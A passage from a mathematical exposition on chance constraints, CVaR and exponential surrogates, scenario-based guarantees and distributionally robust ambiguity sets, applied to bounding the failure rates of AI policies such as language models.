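\end{aligned}
$$

The first step divides both sides by $\alpha\beta$, and the second substitutes $t$. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the smallest value of the last left-hand side is $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)$. The hinge constraint with the best $\beta$ is therefore equivalent to $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) \le \tau$, or equally $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z-\tau) \le 0$, except possibly for a policy whose CVaR is exactly $\tau$.

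Fixing $\beta$ in advance amounts to guessing the cutoff $t$. A wrong guess makes the left-hand side larger than the CVaR and the constraint stricter than necessary. Entesari and Fazlyab's method for fine-tuning language models fixes $\beta = 10$, with a threshold of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.05. With these numbers, the hinge is ten times the cost, or zero if the cost is negative. The constraint therefore requires the average cost, with negative costs counted as zero, to be at most $\alpha\tau = 0.005$, the same limit that Markov's inequality gives.

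The exponential leads back to entropic risk. Taking logarithms of $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta(Z-\tau)}] \le \alpha$ and dividing by $\beta$ gives

$$\rho_\beta(Z) \;\le\; \tau - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The entropic risk must stay below the threshold by a margin that grows as the tolerance shrinks. The underlying inequality is a Chernoff bound, and Nemirovski and Shapiro call the version with the best $\beta$ the Bernstein approximation.

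*Robust Portfolio Optimization under Ambiguous Chance Constraints* (2023) takes the quadratic route, with a piecewise quadratic function in the role of $\psi$. If one drops the clipping from the squared hinge, the plain square $(1+\beta z)^2$ still never falls below the step. Its average depends only on the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost. For $\mu < \tau$ this average is $(1-\beta(\tau-\mu))^2 + \beta^2\sigma^2$, and choosing the best $\beta$ gives Cantelli's inequality:

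$$P(Z > \tau) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\tau-\mu)^2}.$$

The plain square requires only estimates of a mean and a variance, but it rises again for very low costs, so unusually harmless episodes count against a policy.

### How much caution each surrogate adds

Suppose the cost is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the tolerance is 5%. Each constraint then requires the mean to lie some distance below the threshold, and a larger distance means a more cautious constraint.

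The exact chance constraint requires a margin of 1.645, which a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. For CVaR, the margin is the height of the normal curve at 1.645 divided by the tolerance, $0.1031/0.05 = 2.06$. The exponential bound has its smallest value, $e^{-m^2/2}$, when $\beta$ equals the margin $m$, and setting that value to 0.05 gives $m = \sqrt{2\ln 20} = 2.45$. Cantelli's inequality requires a margin of $\sqrt{1/0.05 - 1} = \sqrt{19} = 4.36$.

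| Constraint | Margin below the threshold | Resulting failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chance constraint | 1.645 | 5% |
| CVaR (hinge with the best $\beta$) | 2.06 | 2.0% |
| Squared hinge with the best $\beta$ | 2.17 | 1.5% |
| Hinge with $\beta = 10$ | 2.29 | 1.1% |
| Exponential with the best $\beta$ | 2.45 | 0.7% |
| Cantelli | 4.36 | 0.0007% |

If a team accepts one failure in 20, a policy that only just satisfies the corresponding CVaR constraint fails one time in 50, and one that only just satisfies the Cantelli constraint fails about one time in 150,000.

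Cantelli's inequality requires such a large margin because it has to hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance. Consider a policy whose cost is 0 in 95% of episodes and 100 in the other 5%. Its mean cost is 5 and its standard deviation is 21.8, so a cost of 100 is 4.36 standard deviations above the mean and still occurs 5% of the time. If the cost is known to be roughly normal, most of the margin protects against distributions that do not occur. Tangri and Calliess build a reinforcement learning method on the inequality and accept the larger margin because the estimate uses every episode instead of only the worst few, and so remains stable at small tolerances.

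How much stricter CVaR is than the chance constraint depends on the shape of the tail. If costs are spread evenly over the tail, a policy at the CVaR limit fails 2.5% of the time, half of what the chance constraint permits. If every failure costs 100, everything else costs 0 and the threshold is 25, the policy may fail only 1.25% of the time. Capping all costs at 30 before computing the CVaR would raise this to about 4.2% without changing which episodes count as failures, but training would then give the policy no incentive to reduce the cost of a failure from 100 to 30. Part of CVaR's extra caution is therefore a limit on severity, as Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros (2018) point out in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*.

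The exponential is looser than the hinge, but it is easier to compute when the cost is a sum of independent random terms. The average of the exponential then splits into a product with one factor per term, which a computer can evaluate without sampling. CVaR rarely has a formula, and Nemirovski considers estimating it by simulation completely impractical when the tolerance is very small.

Nemirovski and Shapiro tested the exponential surrogate on a problem that divides one dollar between cash and 64 risky assets. The goal was to maximize the profit that the portfolio would reach with at least 95% probability. The surrogate gave 5.86 cents, but in 10,000 simulations the portfolio fell short of this only 0.2% of the time, when 5% was allowed. They then raised the tolerance inside the surrogate from 5% to 30%. The profit rose to 6.89 cents and the shortfall rate to 4.3%, still within the limit.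 A separate calculation showed that no portfolio could reach more than about 7.99 cents with the required probability.

After this adjustment, the surrogate's tolerance is 30%, so it guarantees only that the shortfall rate is at most 30%. The evidence for 5% comes from the simulations rather than from a proof. Developers of AI systems can do the same if they measure the failure rate on fresh data after each adjustment. This works less well for very rare failures because measuring their rate takes too many trials.

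### Sampling the constraint

Some researchers keep the exact constraint but apply it to a sample. Shen and Jiang (2021), in *Convex Chance-Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, describe a line of work that turns the sampled problem into a mixed-integer program, in which some variables can take only whole values. This method, sample average approximation, draws $N$ outcomes and gives each a variable $b_i$ that is 0 or 1:

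$$Z_i - \tau \le M b_i \quad \text{for every } i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i \le \alpha N.$$

Here $Z_i$ is the cost of outcome $i$, and $M$ is larger than any possible excess over the limit. Setting $b_i = 1$ lets outcome $i$ violate the limit, and the constraint on the sum caps how many outcomes may do so. This formulation is exact for the sample, so it avoids the added conservatism of a surrogate. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) notes that CVaR often gives considerably worse solutions than formulations of this kind.

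The hard part is choosing the $b_i$. Solvers for linear problems can rule out most combinations without trying them. Cao and Zavala (2020), in *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs*, regard the exact method as intractable for their larger nonlinear examples, a wind turbine and a flare system. Those problems are much smaller than training a language model, where evaluating even one combination would take a training run.

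The scenario approach avoids the whole-number variables by requiring the policy to satisfy the constraint on every sampled outcome. The resulting problem is convex if the original was convex for each outcome. In that case, a limited sample also bounds the average failure rate on new outcomes. If one more outcome is drawn after solving the problem with $N$ samples, the solution can fail on it only if adding it to the problem would change the solution. An outcome whose removal would change the solution is called a support sample, and a convex problem with $d$ adjustable numbers has at most $d$ of them. The $N+1$ outcomes are interchangeable, so the extra one is a support sample with probability at most $d/(N+1)$. The failure rate, averaged over possible datasets, is therefore at most $d/(N+1)$.

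A guarantee for a single dataset takes more samples. For the failure rate to be at most $\alpha$, except with a probability of $\delta$ over the data drawn, it is enough that

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\alpha}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + d\Big).$$

With ten adjustable numbers, a tolerance of 5% and $\delta$ of one in a million, this gives 953 samples. *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020) has a slightly sharper version with $d-1$ in place of $d$, which gives 913. Reducing $\delta$ a thousandfold adds only 276 samples, while halving the tolerance doubles the number needed.

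The dimension $d$ rules this out for large networks. A model with a billion parameters would need 40 billion samples and would have to satisfy the constraint on all of them. The original rules required even more samples. The one Nemirovski and Shapiro used required 14,684 for their portfolio problem, while the formula above gives 2,917. With 14,684 samples, the portfolio fell short in 0.1% of simulations. With 550, a number not proven to be sufficient, it fell short in 4.0%, so both rules were far too cautious for that problem.

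Convexity enters these results in only one place. According to *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), its sole role is to cap the number of support samples at $d$, and any other valid cap would do as well. Marco Campi and Simone Garatti, who developed much of this theory, went on to count the support samples after solving the problem instead of bounding them beforehand. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, present this result in a software package. If the solution has $k$ support samples, with $k$ below $N$, let $t$ be the number between 0 and 1 that solves

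$$\frac{\delta}{N}\sum_{i=k}^{N-1}\binom{i}{k}t^{\,i-k} = \binom{N}{k}t^{\,N-k}.$$

Then the failure rate is at most $1-t$, except with probability $\delta$. For 1,000 samples and a $\delta$ of one in a million, the bound is 3.8% with ten support samples and 16% with a hundred. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, so a huge network with few support samples would have a good guarantee.

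It is hard to show that a network has few support samples. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) explains why the result is hard to use without convexity. The number of support samples can be as high as $N$, in which case the bound gives no useful guarantee, and nobody can tell in advance how many samples will be enough. Finding the support samples may require solving the problem again with each outcome removed in turn, which could mean 1,000 further training runs for a network with 1,000 safety prompts. The bound also applies to the best solution, which training may not find.

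The theory allows a policy to fail on some of its training samples at a penalty, but Wooding and colleagues count each failed sample as a support sample. A policy that fails on 30 of 1,000 prompts therefore has at least 30 support samples.

Gallo and colleagues overcome most of these obstacles when the uncertain quantity is a separate term in each constraint, as when power plants must meet an unknown demand. Their bound is easy to compute and holds for any feasible solution, even a suboptimal one. A prompt to a language model is not a separate term of this kind, because the network transforms it layer by layer. For most teams that train networks, testing on fresh data is a simpler way to get a guarantee.

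### What carries over to neural networks

The inequality behind safe surrogates does not depend on convexity. Since $\psi$ is at least as large as the step function for each outcome, if the average of $\psi$ over a dataset is at most $\alpha$, then at most an $\alpha$ share of that dataset exceeds the threshold. This holds for networks with a billion weights as well as for linear programs, wherever training stops.

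However, it does not cover other data. Nemirovski notes that in some problems, some of the solutions permitted by the samples violate the true chance constraint, no matter how many samples there are. The scenario approach deals with this by limiting its guarantee to the optimal solution. A large network can satisfy a constraint on every training prompt by memorizing suitable responses, and a surrogate computed on the same prompts would not reveal the memorization.

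The claims about optimality also fail to hold when the policy is a neural network. In a convex problem, the solver finds the best policy that the surrogate permits, so any lost performance comes from the surrogate being too conservative. A network may also lose performance because training stopped at a poor local solution, and the two causes cannot be told apart from its final scores.

Computing CVaR separately in each small batch tends to make a policy look safer than it is. With ten responses per batch and a tolerance of 5%, the worst 5% of a batch is half a response, so the batch's CVaR is its highest cost. For the normal cost above, the highest of ten values exceeds the mean by 1.54 on average, while the true CVaR exceeds it by 2.06. Sharing one cutoff $t$ across all batches, and updating it along with the weights, removes this bias because each batch then estimates an ordinary average.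 Individual batches are still noisy, so Entesari and Fazlyab suggest tightening the constraint slightly.

The surrogates also weight responses differently in the gradient. With $\beta = 10$, the hinge gives a response at the threshold the same weight as one that exceeds it by 1, while the exponential gives the worse response about 22,000 times as much. A single response that the cost model has scored wrongly can therefore dominate an update under the exponential, which is one reason to prefer the hinge when the scores are unreliable.

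The network already makes the problem nonconvex, so there is less reason to insist on a convex $\psi$. A common alternative is the logistic sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and closely approximates the step when $\beta$ is large. In the normal example with $\beta = 10$, it requires a margin of only 1.67 and gives a failure rate of 4.7%, close to the permitted 5%.

The curve is more accurate but does not provide the safety guarantee, because its height at the threshold is one half, so it counts a response just above the threshold as about half a failure. If 10% of responses are just above the threshold and the rest are far below it, the average is about 5%, and a policy can pass a tolerance of about 5% while failing twice as often as permitted. The failure rate cannot exceed twice the tolerance, because the curve is at least one half for every failure. A team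 can therefore restore the guarantee by halving the tolerance, but this brings back much of the caution it was trying to avoid.

Cao and Zavala instead stretch and shift the sigmoid so that it stays above the step:

$$\psi(z) = \Big[\,2\,\frac{1+\nu}{\nu + e^{-\beta z}} - 1\Big]_+ .$$

This function equals 1 at the threshold and never exceeds $1 + 2/\nu$, so a very large cost counts little more than one just above the threshold. It is a safe surrogate for any positive $\nu$ and $\beta$. Under mild conditions, it approaches the exact constraint as both grow together, which no convex surrogate can do in general.

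A steep curve is hard to optimize, though, because its gradient is large near the threshold and almost zero elsewhere. With the plain sigmoid at $\beta = 10$, a response that exceeds the threshold by 1 has about 1/5,500 of the weight of a response at the threshold, so training does almost nothing to correct the worst failures. Cao and Zavala therefore begin with the CVaR constraint and use its solution to set the first, gentle sigmoid. They then sharpen the curve in stages, starting each stage from the previous solution. If every stage found the best solution, performance could only improve from one to the next, but in their large examples they settled for local solutions, as anyone training a network would have to.

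## Allowing for a wrong distribution: choosing and sizing an ambiguity set

Every constraint so far refers to one distribution, usually the one behind the training data. A policy that fails on 5% of those prompts may fail on 10% of next year's. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) therefore requires a constraint to hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set $\mathcal{A}$, usually built around the nominal distribution $\hat P$ that the data suggest. A limit $b$ on the average cost and a chance constraint become

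$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{E}_Q[Z] \le b \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{A}} Q(Z > \tau) \le \alpha,$$

where "sup" stands for the largest value that any distribution $Q$ in the set reaches or approaches. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

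A useful ambiguity set $\mathcal{A}$ lies between two extremes. If $\mathcal{A}$ contains only $\hat P$, the constraints are the ordinary ones. If it contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, only the worst outcome matters, and the planner again faces the game against nature that Charnes and his colleagues gave up.

An ambiguity set usually contains infinitely many distributions, so nobody can check them one by one. Duality replaces the search for the worst one with a minimization over a few multipliers. Any permitted values of the multipliers give an upper bound on the worst case, just as any trial cutoff in the CVaR formula gives an upper bound on CVaR. Training can adjust the multipliers along with the policy, and a poor choice can only make the constraint stricter than necessary.

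### Fixing the mean and the variance

Scarf's set contains every distribution with a given mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. To bound the average of some function $h(Z)$ of the cost, one can reuse the argument behind Cantelli's inequality, with $h$ in place of the step function, and look for the quadratic with the lowest average that never falls below $h$:

$$\min_{a_0, a_1, a_2} \; a_0 + a_1\mu + a_2(\mu^2 + \sigma^2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_0 + a_1 z + a_2 z^2 \ge h(z) \;\text{ for every possible } z.$$

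The same argument, with a straight line and a random variable that cannot be negative, gives Markov's inequality. Kuhn and colleagues point out that such classical inequalities are solutions of DRO problems.

An ambiguity set that fixes the mean and variance contains every cost distribution with those two values, whatever its shape. Because the mean is fixed, the set doesn't tighten a limit $b$ on average cost. Kuhn and colleagues describe a 2010 set by Delage and Ye that lets the mean and variance vary too. For a single cost, the true mean can lie up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ estimated standard deviations $\hat\sigma$ from the estimate $\hat\mu$, so the limit becomes $\hat\mu + \sqrt{\gamma}\,\hat\sigma \le b$.

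Collecting more data does not make moment sets less conservative. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, note that these sets do not shrink to a single distribution as the sample grows. Even if a million samples show that costs are close to normal, the set still includes the lopsided distributions that make Cantelli's margin wide.

### Reweighting the cases in the data

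Divergence balls keep the outcomes in the data and change how common they are. Let $w$ be the probability of an outcome under $Q$ divided by its probability under $\hat P$, so that $w = 2$ means the outcome has become twice as common. A divergence averages a convex penalty $f$ on these ratios, with $f(1) = 0$:

$$D_f(Q, \hat P) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[f(w)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence uses $f(w) = w \ln w - w + 1$, the chi-square divergence uses $(w-1)^2$, and total variation uses $\tfrac12|w-1|$. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

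The ball contains every distribution with a divergence of at most $\varepsilon$, the radius. The same radius allows different shifts under different divergences. The earlier policy has a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the other 10%. If its failure rate doubles to 20%, the total variation is 0.1, the chi-square divergence is 0.11 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.044.

Kuhn and colleagues prove a dual formula that covers the whole family:

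$$\sup_{Q} \mathbb{E}_Q[Z] = \min_{t,\; \lambda \ge 0} \; t + \lambda\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Big[\lambda f^*\Big(\frac{Z - t}{\lambda}\Big)\Big], \qquad f^*(s) = \sup_{w \ge 0}\,\{sw - f(w)\}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is a price per unit of divergence, and $f^*$ finds the most damaging weight for each outcome at that price. For Kullback–Leibler, $f^*(s) = e^s - 1$, and minimizing over $t$ leaves the entropic risk $\rho_\beta$ with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. The other two also simplify:

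| Ball of radius $\varepsilon$ | Worst-case mean | Value for the 90/10 policy at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | $\min_{\beta > 0}\{\rho_\beta(Z) + \varepsilon/\beta\}$ | 25.7 |
| Chi-square | $\mu + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sigma$ | 19.5 |
| Total variation | $\varepsilon\, z_{\max} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}(Z)$ | 20 |

The chi-square formula is exact unless it requires a negative weight on some outcome, in which case it gives an upper bound. In the last row, $z_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost, here 100. The policy has a nominal mean cost of 10 and a budget of 25. It passes under two of the balls and narrowly fails under the Kullback–Leibler ball.

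The distributions these balls exclude matter more than the differences in the table. The Kullback–Leibler and chi-square divergences are infinite whenever $Q$ gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under $\hat P$. A ball around 10,000 logged prompts therefore contains only reweightings of those prompts. A policy that never fails on them has a worst-case failure rate of zero at every radius, however badly it handles a style of attack missing from the log. Chen and colleagues call this undesirable when data are scarce or high-dimensional, and prompt logs are usually both.

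Total variation is different because moving probability to a new outcome adds only a finite distance. The worst-case mean therefore depends on the worst possible outcome, even if it was never logged. If an unlogged episode could have a loss of 10,000, the worst-case mean in the table rises from 20 to 1,010. Much of the literature avoids this by using a restricted ball that excludes new outcomes, so readers need to know which ball a total-variation guarantee uses.

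Kuhn and colleagues distinguish the usual Kullback–Leibler ball from one that reverses the arguments and measures the divergence of $\hat P$ from $Q$. Unlike the usual ball, the reversed ball admits outcomes that have zero probability under $\hat P$, with a total probability of up to $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$, or 9.5% at a radius of 0.1.

### Moving to cases nobody has seen

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to travel. Kuhn and colleagues compare the two distributions to piles of sand, with the distance as the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. If $d(x, \hat x)$ is the distance between two situations, then

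$$W(Q, \hat P) = \inf \; \mathbb{E}\big[d(x, \hat x)\big],$$

where the infimum covers all ways of pairing situations $x$ from $Q$ with situations $\hat x$ from $\hat P$. Moving every situation by 0.1 can use the same budget as moving a tenth of them by 1.

A Wasserstein ball around the data includes situations that nobody has recorded, provided that they are close to recorded ones. Writing $c(x)$ for the policy's cost in situation $x$, the dual is

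$$\sup_{Q}\, \mathbb{E}_Q[c(x)] = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \lambda\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Big[\sup_x \big\{c(x) - \lambda\, d(x, \hat x)\big\}\Big].$$

For each recorded situation, the inner problem is to search nearby for one with a higher loss, subtracting a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance. With a neural network, this search is an adversarial attack. If the attack misses the worst situation, it underestimates the worst-case loss, and the constraint can become too lenient.

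A variant limits how far each data point may move, rather than the average distance. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst-case mean loss is then the highest loss within distance $\varepsilon$ of each data point, averaged over the data. Adversarial training of image classifiers tries to minimize this quantity.

In some models the inner search has an exact answer. Let the cost be linear, $c(x) = v \cdot x$, with no limits on $x$. If $\lambda$ is smaller than the steepest slope of $c$, which is the dual norm $\|v\|_*$, moving further always pays and the supremum is infinite. If $\lambda$ is at least $\|v\|_*$, moving never pays. The best choice is $\lambda = \|v\|_*$, which gives

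$$\sup_{Q}\, \mathbb{E}_Q[v \cdot x] = \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[v \cdot x] + \varepsilon\,\|v\|_*.$$

The robust constraint is the ordinary one plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, the kind of regularizer used to prevent overfitting. If distance is Euclidean, the penalty is the Euclidean norm of $v$. If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, as in the lasso. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this equivalence is also exact for logistic regression and many other linear prediction models.

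For other costs, the penalty is only an upper bound. If $c$ never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, the worst-case mean is at most the nominal mean plus $L\varepsilon$. This bound can be very loose when the steep part of $c$ is short. For example, a cost between 0 and 100 cannot average more than 100, however large $L\varepsilon$ is. A provable $L$ for a deep network tends to be enormous, and a failure indicator has no finite $L$ because it jumps from 0 to 1.

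Choosing the distance $d$ is harder. For a robot, $d$ can be in metres, and moving a box ten centimetres from its position in the training data is clearly a small change. Prompts have no such scale. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" differ by a few characters but ask about very different things, while translating a request for a weapon recipe changes almost every character but not the harm. Distances between learned vector representations handle translation better. But many vectors correspond to no prompt, and there is no guarantee that prompts with similar vectors are equally dangerous, so a radius of 0.1 in such a space has no obvious meaning.

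### Mixtures of known groups

A team often knows roughly how its deployment may change, such as more medical questions, more users in one country, or more hacking attempts. It can then divide the data into groups and let only their shares vary. Each distribution in the ambiguity set is a mixture $Q = \sum_g q_g P_g$, where $P_g$ is the distribution within group $g$ and $q_g$ is its share.

If the groups' shares can take any values, the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group. The dual is a small linear program that finds the smallest $t$ that is at least as large as every group's mean. A limit on average cost therefore applies to each group separately, and so does a chance constraint.

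Consider an assistant with three kinds of request:

| Group | Share of training prompts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 90% | 0.2% |
| Medical | 8% | 2% |
| Computer security | 2% | 20% |

The overall failure rate is 0.74%, which satisfies a tolerance of 1%. If the groups' shares of traffic can take any values, the worst case is all security questions, with a failure rate of 20%. Few teams expect that, so they may prefer to limit the shares. If no group's share can more than triple, the worst mixture is 70% everyday, 24% medical and 6% security, with a failure rate of 1.82%. Kuhn and colleagues mention work on uncertain demand that puts a chi-square ball around the shares instead.

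These sets are easy to explain, and each distribution in them might occur in practice. They do not cover groups that nobody listed or changes within a group, such as security users learning to phrase their requests more cleverly. They also need enough data in each group, and a thousand training prompts with these shares would include only 20 about security.

### CVaR is already a worst-case mean

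CVaR, the average cost of the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes, is also the answer to a DRO problem. Take all the distributions that make no outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as it is under $\hat P$. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \sup\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[Z] \;:\; w \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big\}.$$

With $N$ sampled costs $Z_i$, the right-hand side is a linear program:

$$\max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^N q_i Z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha N}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^N q_i = 1.$$

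The solution gives the highest cost as much weight as the cap allows, then the next highest, until the weights add up to 1. This happens after $\alpha N$ samples, so the result is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the costs. The dual of the program is the sample version of Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with the cutoff $t$ as the multiplier for the condition that the weights add up to 1.

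A CVaR constraint is therefore distributionally robust. If the mean cost of the worst 5% of outcomes is at most 25, the average cost will be at most 25 in any deployment where no outcome becomes more than 20 times as common. Any group that makes up at least 5% of the data therefore also has an average cost of at most 25, whether or not anyone has identified the group.

The guarantee covers the average after the shift, not the tail. A team that also wants the tail to stay acceptable can tighten the tolerance. Suppose outcomes may become up to $k$ times as common, a limit that is easier to explain than the size of most other ambiguity sets. The worst-case $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ then equals the nominal $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha/k}$. A chance constraint behaves the same way, since a failure rate of $p$ can rise to $kp$. To keep either constraint at 5% while allowing for a fivefold increase, the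 team trains with a tolerance of 1%.

The exponential surrogate for a chance constraint is also a robust constraint. It requires $\rho_\beta(Z) + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} \le \tau$ for some $\beta$, which is the condition for a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius $\ln(1/\alpha)$, about 3.0 at a tolerance of 5%. Every distribution with $w \le 1/\alpha$ lies inside that ball, because its divergence is an average of $\ln w$ and so cannot exceed $\ln(1/\alpha)$. This is a second reason the exponential surrogate is never less strict than CVaR.

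### Chance constraints with an uncertain distribution

Chance constraints and ambiguity sets fit together best when the set fixes the mean and variance. For a single known distribution, a CVaR constraint is usually stricter than the chance constraint it replaces. Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that this difference disappears in the worst case over all distributions with the same mean and variance, a result that Chen and colleagues summarize. The worst distribution has just two possible costs:

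$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}} \;\text{ with probability } \alpha, \qquad \mu - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}} \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

All the costs in its tail are equal, so their average is no higher than the lowest of them. Both constraints reduce to

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}} \le \tau,$$

which is Cantelli's margin of 4.36 standard deviations at a tolerance of 5%. A team that truly knows only the mean and variance loses nothing by using worst-case CVaR. For joint constraints the equivalence requires a scaling factor for each hazard, and finding the best factors is a nonconvex problem.

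With a divergence ball the chance constraint keeps its form, but its tolerance shrinks. The reason is that only the total probability of failure matters. The most efficient way to raise it from $p$ to $q$ is to multiply the probability of every failure by $q/p$ and that of every other outcome by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. The divergence then depends only on $p$ and $q$. The robust constraint holds if and only if the nominal failure rate is at most some smaller tolerance $\alpha'$, at which the whole radius is just enough to raise the rate to $\alpha$. For Kullback–Leibler, $\alpha'$ solves

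$$\alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{\alpha'} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha'} = \varepsilon.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\alpha'$ is about 0.0027, so the tolerance tightens from 5% to about 0.27%. At this value, the first term is $0.05 \times \ln 18.5 = 0.146$ and the second is $0.95 \times \ln 0.9526 = -0.046$. Their sum is 0.100, equal to $\varepsilon$ after rounding.

For chi-square the condition is $(\alpha - \alpha')^2 = \varepsilon\,\alpha'(1-\alpha')$. For total variation it is simply $\alpha' = \alpha - \varepsilon$.

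| Ball | Nominal tolerance for $\alpha = 5\%$ | Nominal tolerance for $\alpha = 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 3.2% | 0.38% |
| Chi-square, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 1.35% | 0.084% |
| Kullback–Leibler, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 2.5% | 0.16% |
| Kullback–Leibler, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.27% | 0.000017% |
| Total variation, $\varepsilon = 0.02$ | 3% | None |

The last row has no solution at 1% because $0.01 - 0.02$ is negative. If a policy can fail at all, the ball contains a distribution under which it fails at least 2% of the time, so only a policy that cannot fail meets the constraint. Such a policy must never fail under the nominal distribution if the ball is restricted, or anywhere if it is unrestricted.

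The fourth row is attainable in principle, but it requires a failure rate of about one in six million. A radius of 0.1 is modest for ordinary shifts. Moving a normal distribution up by 0.45 standard deviations produces a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1. If costs are normal and the policy fails 0.27% of the time, that shift raises its failure rate to about 1%. The worst distribution in the ball raises it to 5% by making every failure about 19 times as common while hardly changing anything else. Much of the added caution protects against that one peculiar shift. Reversing the order of the two distributions in the divergence rules out a 5% tolerance altogether, because a reversed ball of radius 0.1 can add failures with a probability of 9.5%.

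All these numbers are for an ambiguity set over complete outcomes, meaning the prompt and the policy's response together. This is often too pessimistic, because a change in the prompts users send does not change the probability $s(x)$ that a fixed policy fails on a given prompt $x$. If only the prompts are uncertain, one should treat $s(x)$ as the loss and bound its worst-case mean. A policy that fails 0.5% of the time on every possible prompt then satisfies a tolerance of 1% at any radius, whereas a total-variation ball of 2% over complete outcomes would give it a worst-case failure rate of 2.5%. Estimating $s(x)$ requires several responses to each prompt, but this may well take fewer resources than training to the stricter tolerance.

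### Distance to failure

With a Wasserstein ball, what counts is how close the recorded situations are to failure. For each of $N$ recorded situations, let $d_i$ be the distance to the nearest situation in which the policy fails, or zero if it already fails there. Sort these distances from smallest to largest. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a positive radius, the robust chance constraint is equivalent to

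$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha N} d_{(i)} \ge \varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the least transport needed to make an $\alpha$ share of the data fail. If that amount is at least the ball's radius, no distribution in the ball has a failure rate above $\alpha$. Xie reached a similar result independently in the same year.

Suppose there are 100 recorded situations and the tolerance is 5%. The policy already fails in one of them, and the next five are at distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 from failure. Counting the failing situation as 0, the five smallest distances add up to 2.0, so the policy satisfies the constraint up to a radius of 0.02. At a radius of 0.03, the situations can move a total distance of 3.0, which is enough to move all five into failure and raise the worst-case failure rate to 6%. Equivalently, the most vulnerable 5% of situations must be at least $\varepsilon/\alpha$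 from failure on average. At a tolerance of 0.1%, the same radius requires an average distance 50 times as large.

Every policy, even one that always fails, satisfies the inequality at a radius of exactly zero, so the inequality is useless there. Chen and colleagues mention this exception, which could easily mislead anyone who codes the formula and tests it with $\varepsilon = 0$.

For linear constraints, the distances have a formula, and the whole problem becomes a mixed-integer program with one binary variable per sample. The sampled chance constraint without robustness has the same number of binary variables, so robustness adds only $N + 1$ continuous variables and $N$ inequalities. The CVaR approximation avoids the binary variables, but Chen and colleagues show that its solutions can be far worse than the exact ones. The equivalence between the CVaR and chance constraints that holds for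 known means and variances therefore does not carry over to Wasserstein balls.

There is no formula for a neural network's distance to failure. An attack that finds a failure at distance 0.6 proves only that the true distance is 0.6 or less. Distances measured this way can be too large but never too small, so the check may pass a policy that it should reject. If the cost changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then $(\tau - c(\hat x_i))_+ / L$ is a lower bound on $d_i$, and using it makes the check conservative. But $L$ is typically so large for deep networks that hardly any policy would pass.

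One further set suits language models in outline. The Lévy–Prokhorov ball lets a share $\varepsilon$ of the data change completely and the rest move by at most $\varepsilon$. From the formula that Kuhn and colleagues give for its worst-case mean, it follows that the worst-case failure rate is

$$\min\big\{1,\; \varepsilon + \hat P(d_i \le \varepsilon)\big\},$$

provided that failure is possible somewhere. The second term covers rewordings of familiar prompts, and the first covers a small share of prompts unlike any in the data. It is odd that one number sets both allowances, but a team can rescale the distance to separate them. The first term also brings back the floor from total variation: a tolerance below $\varepsilon$ is out of reach.

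### Setting the radius

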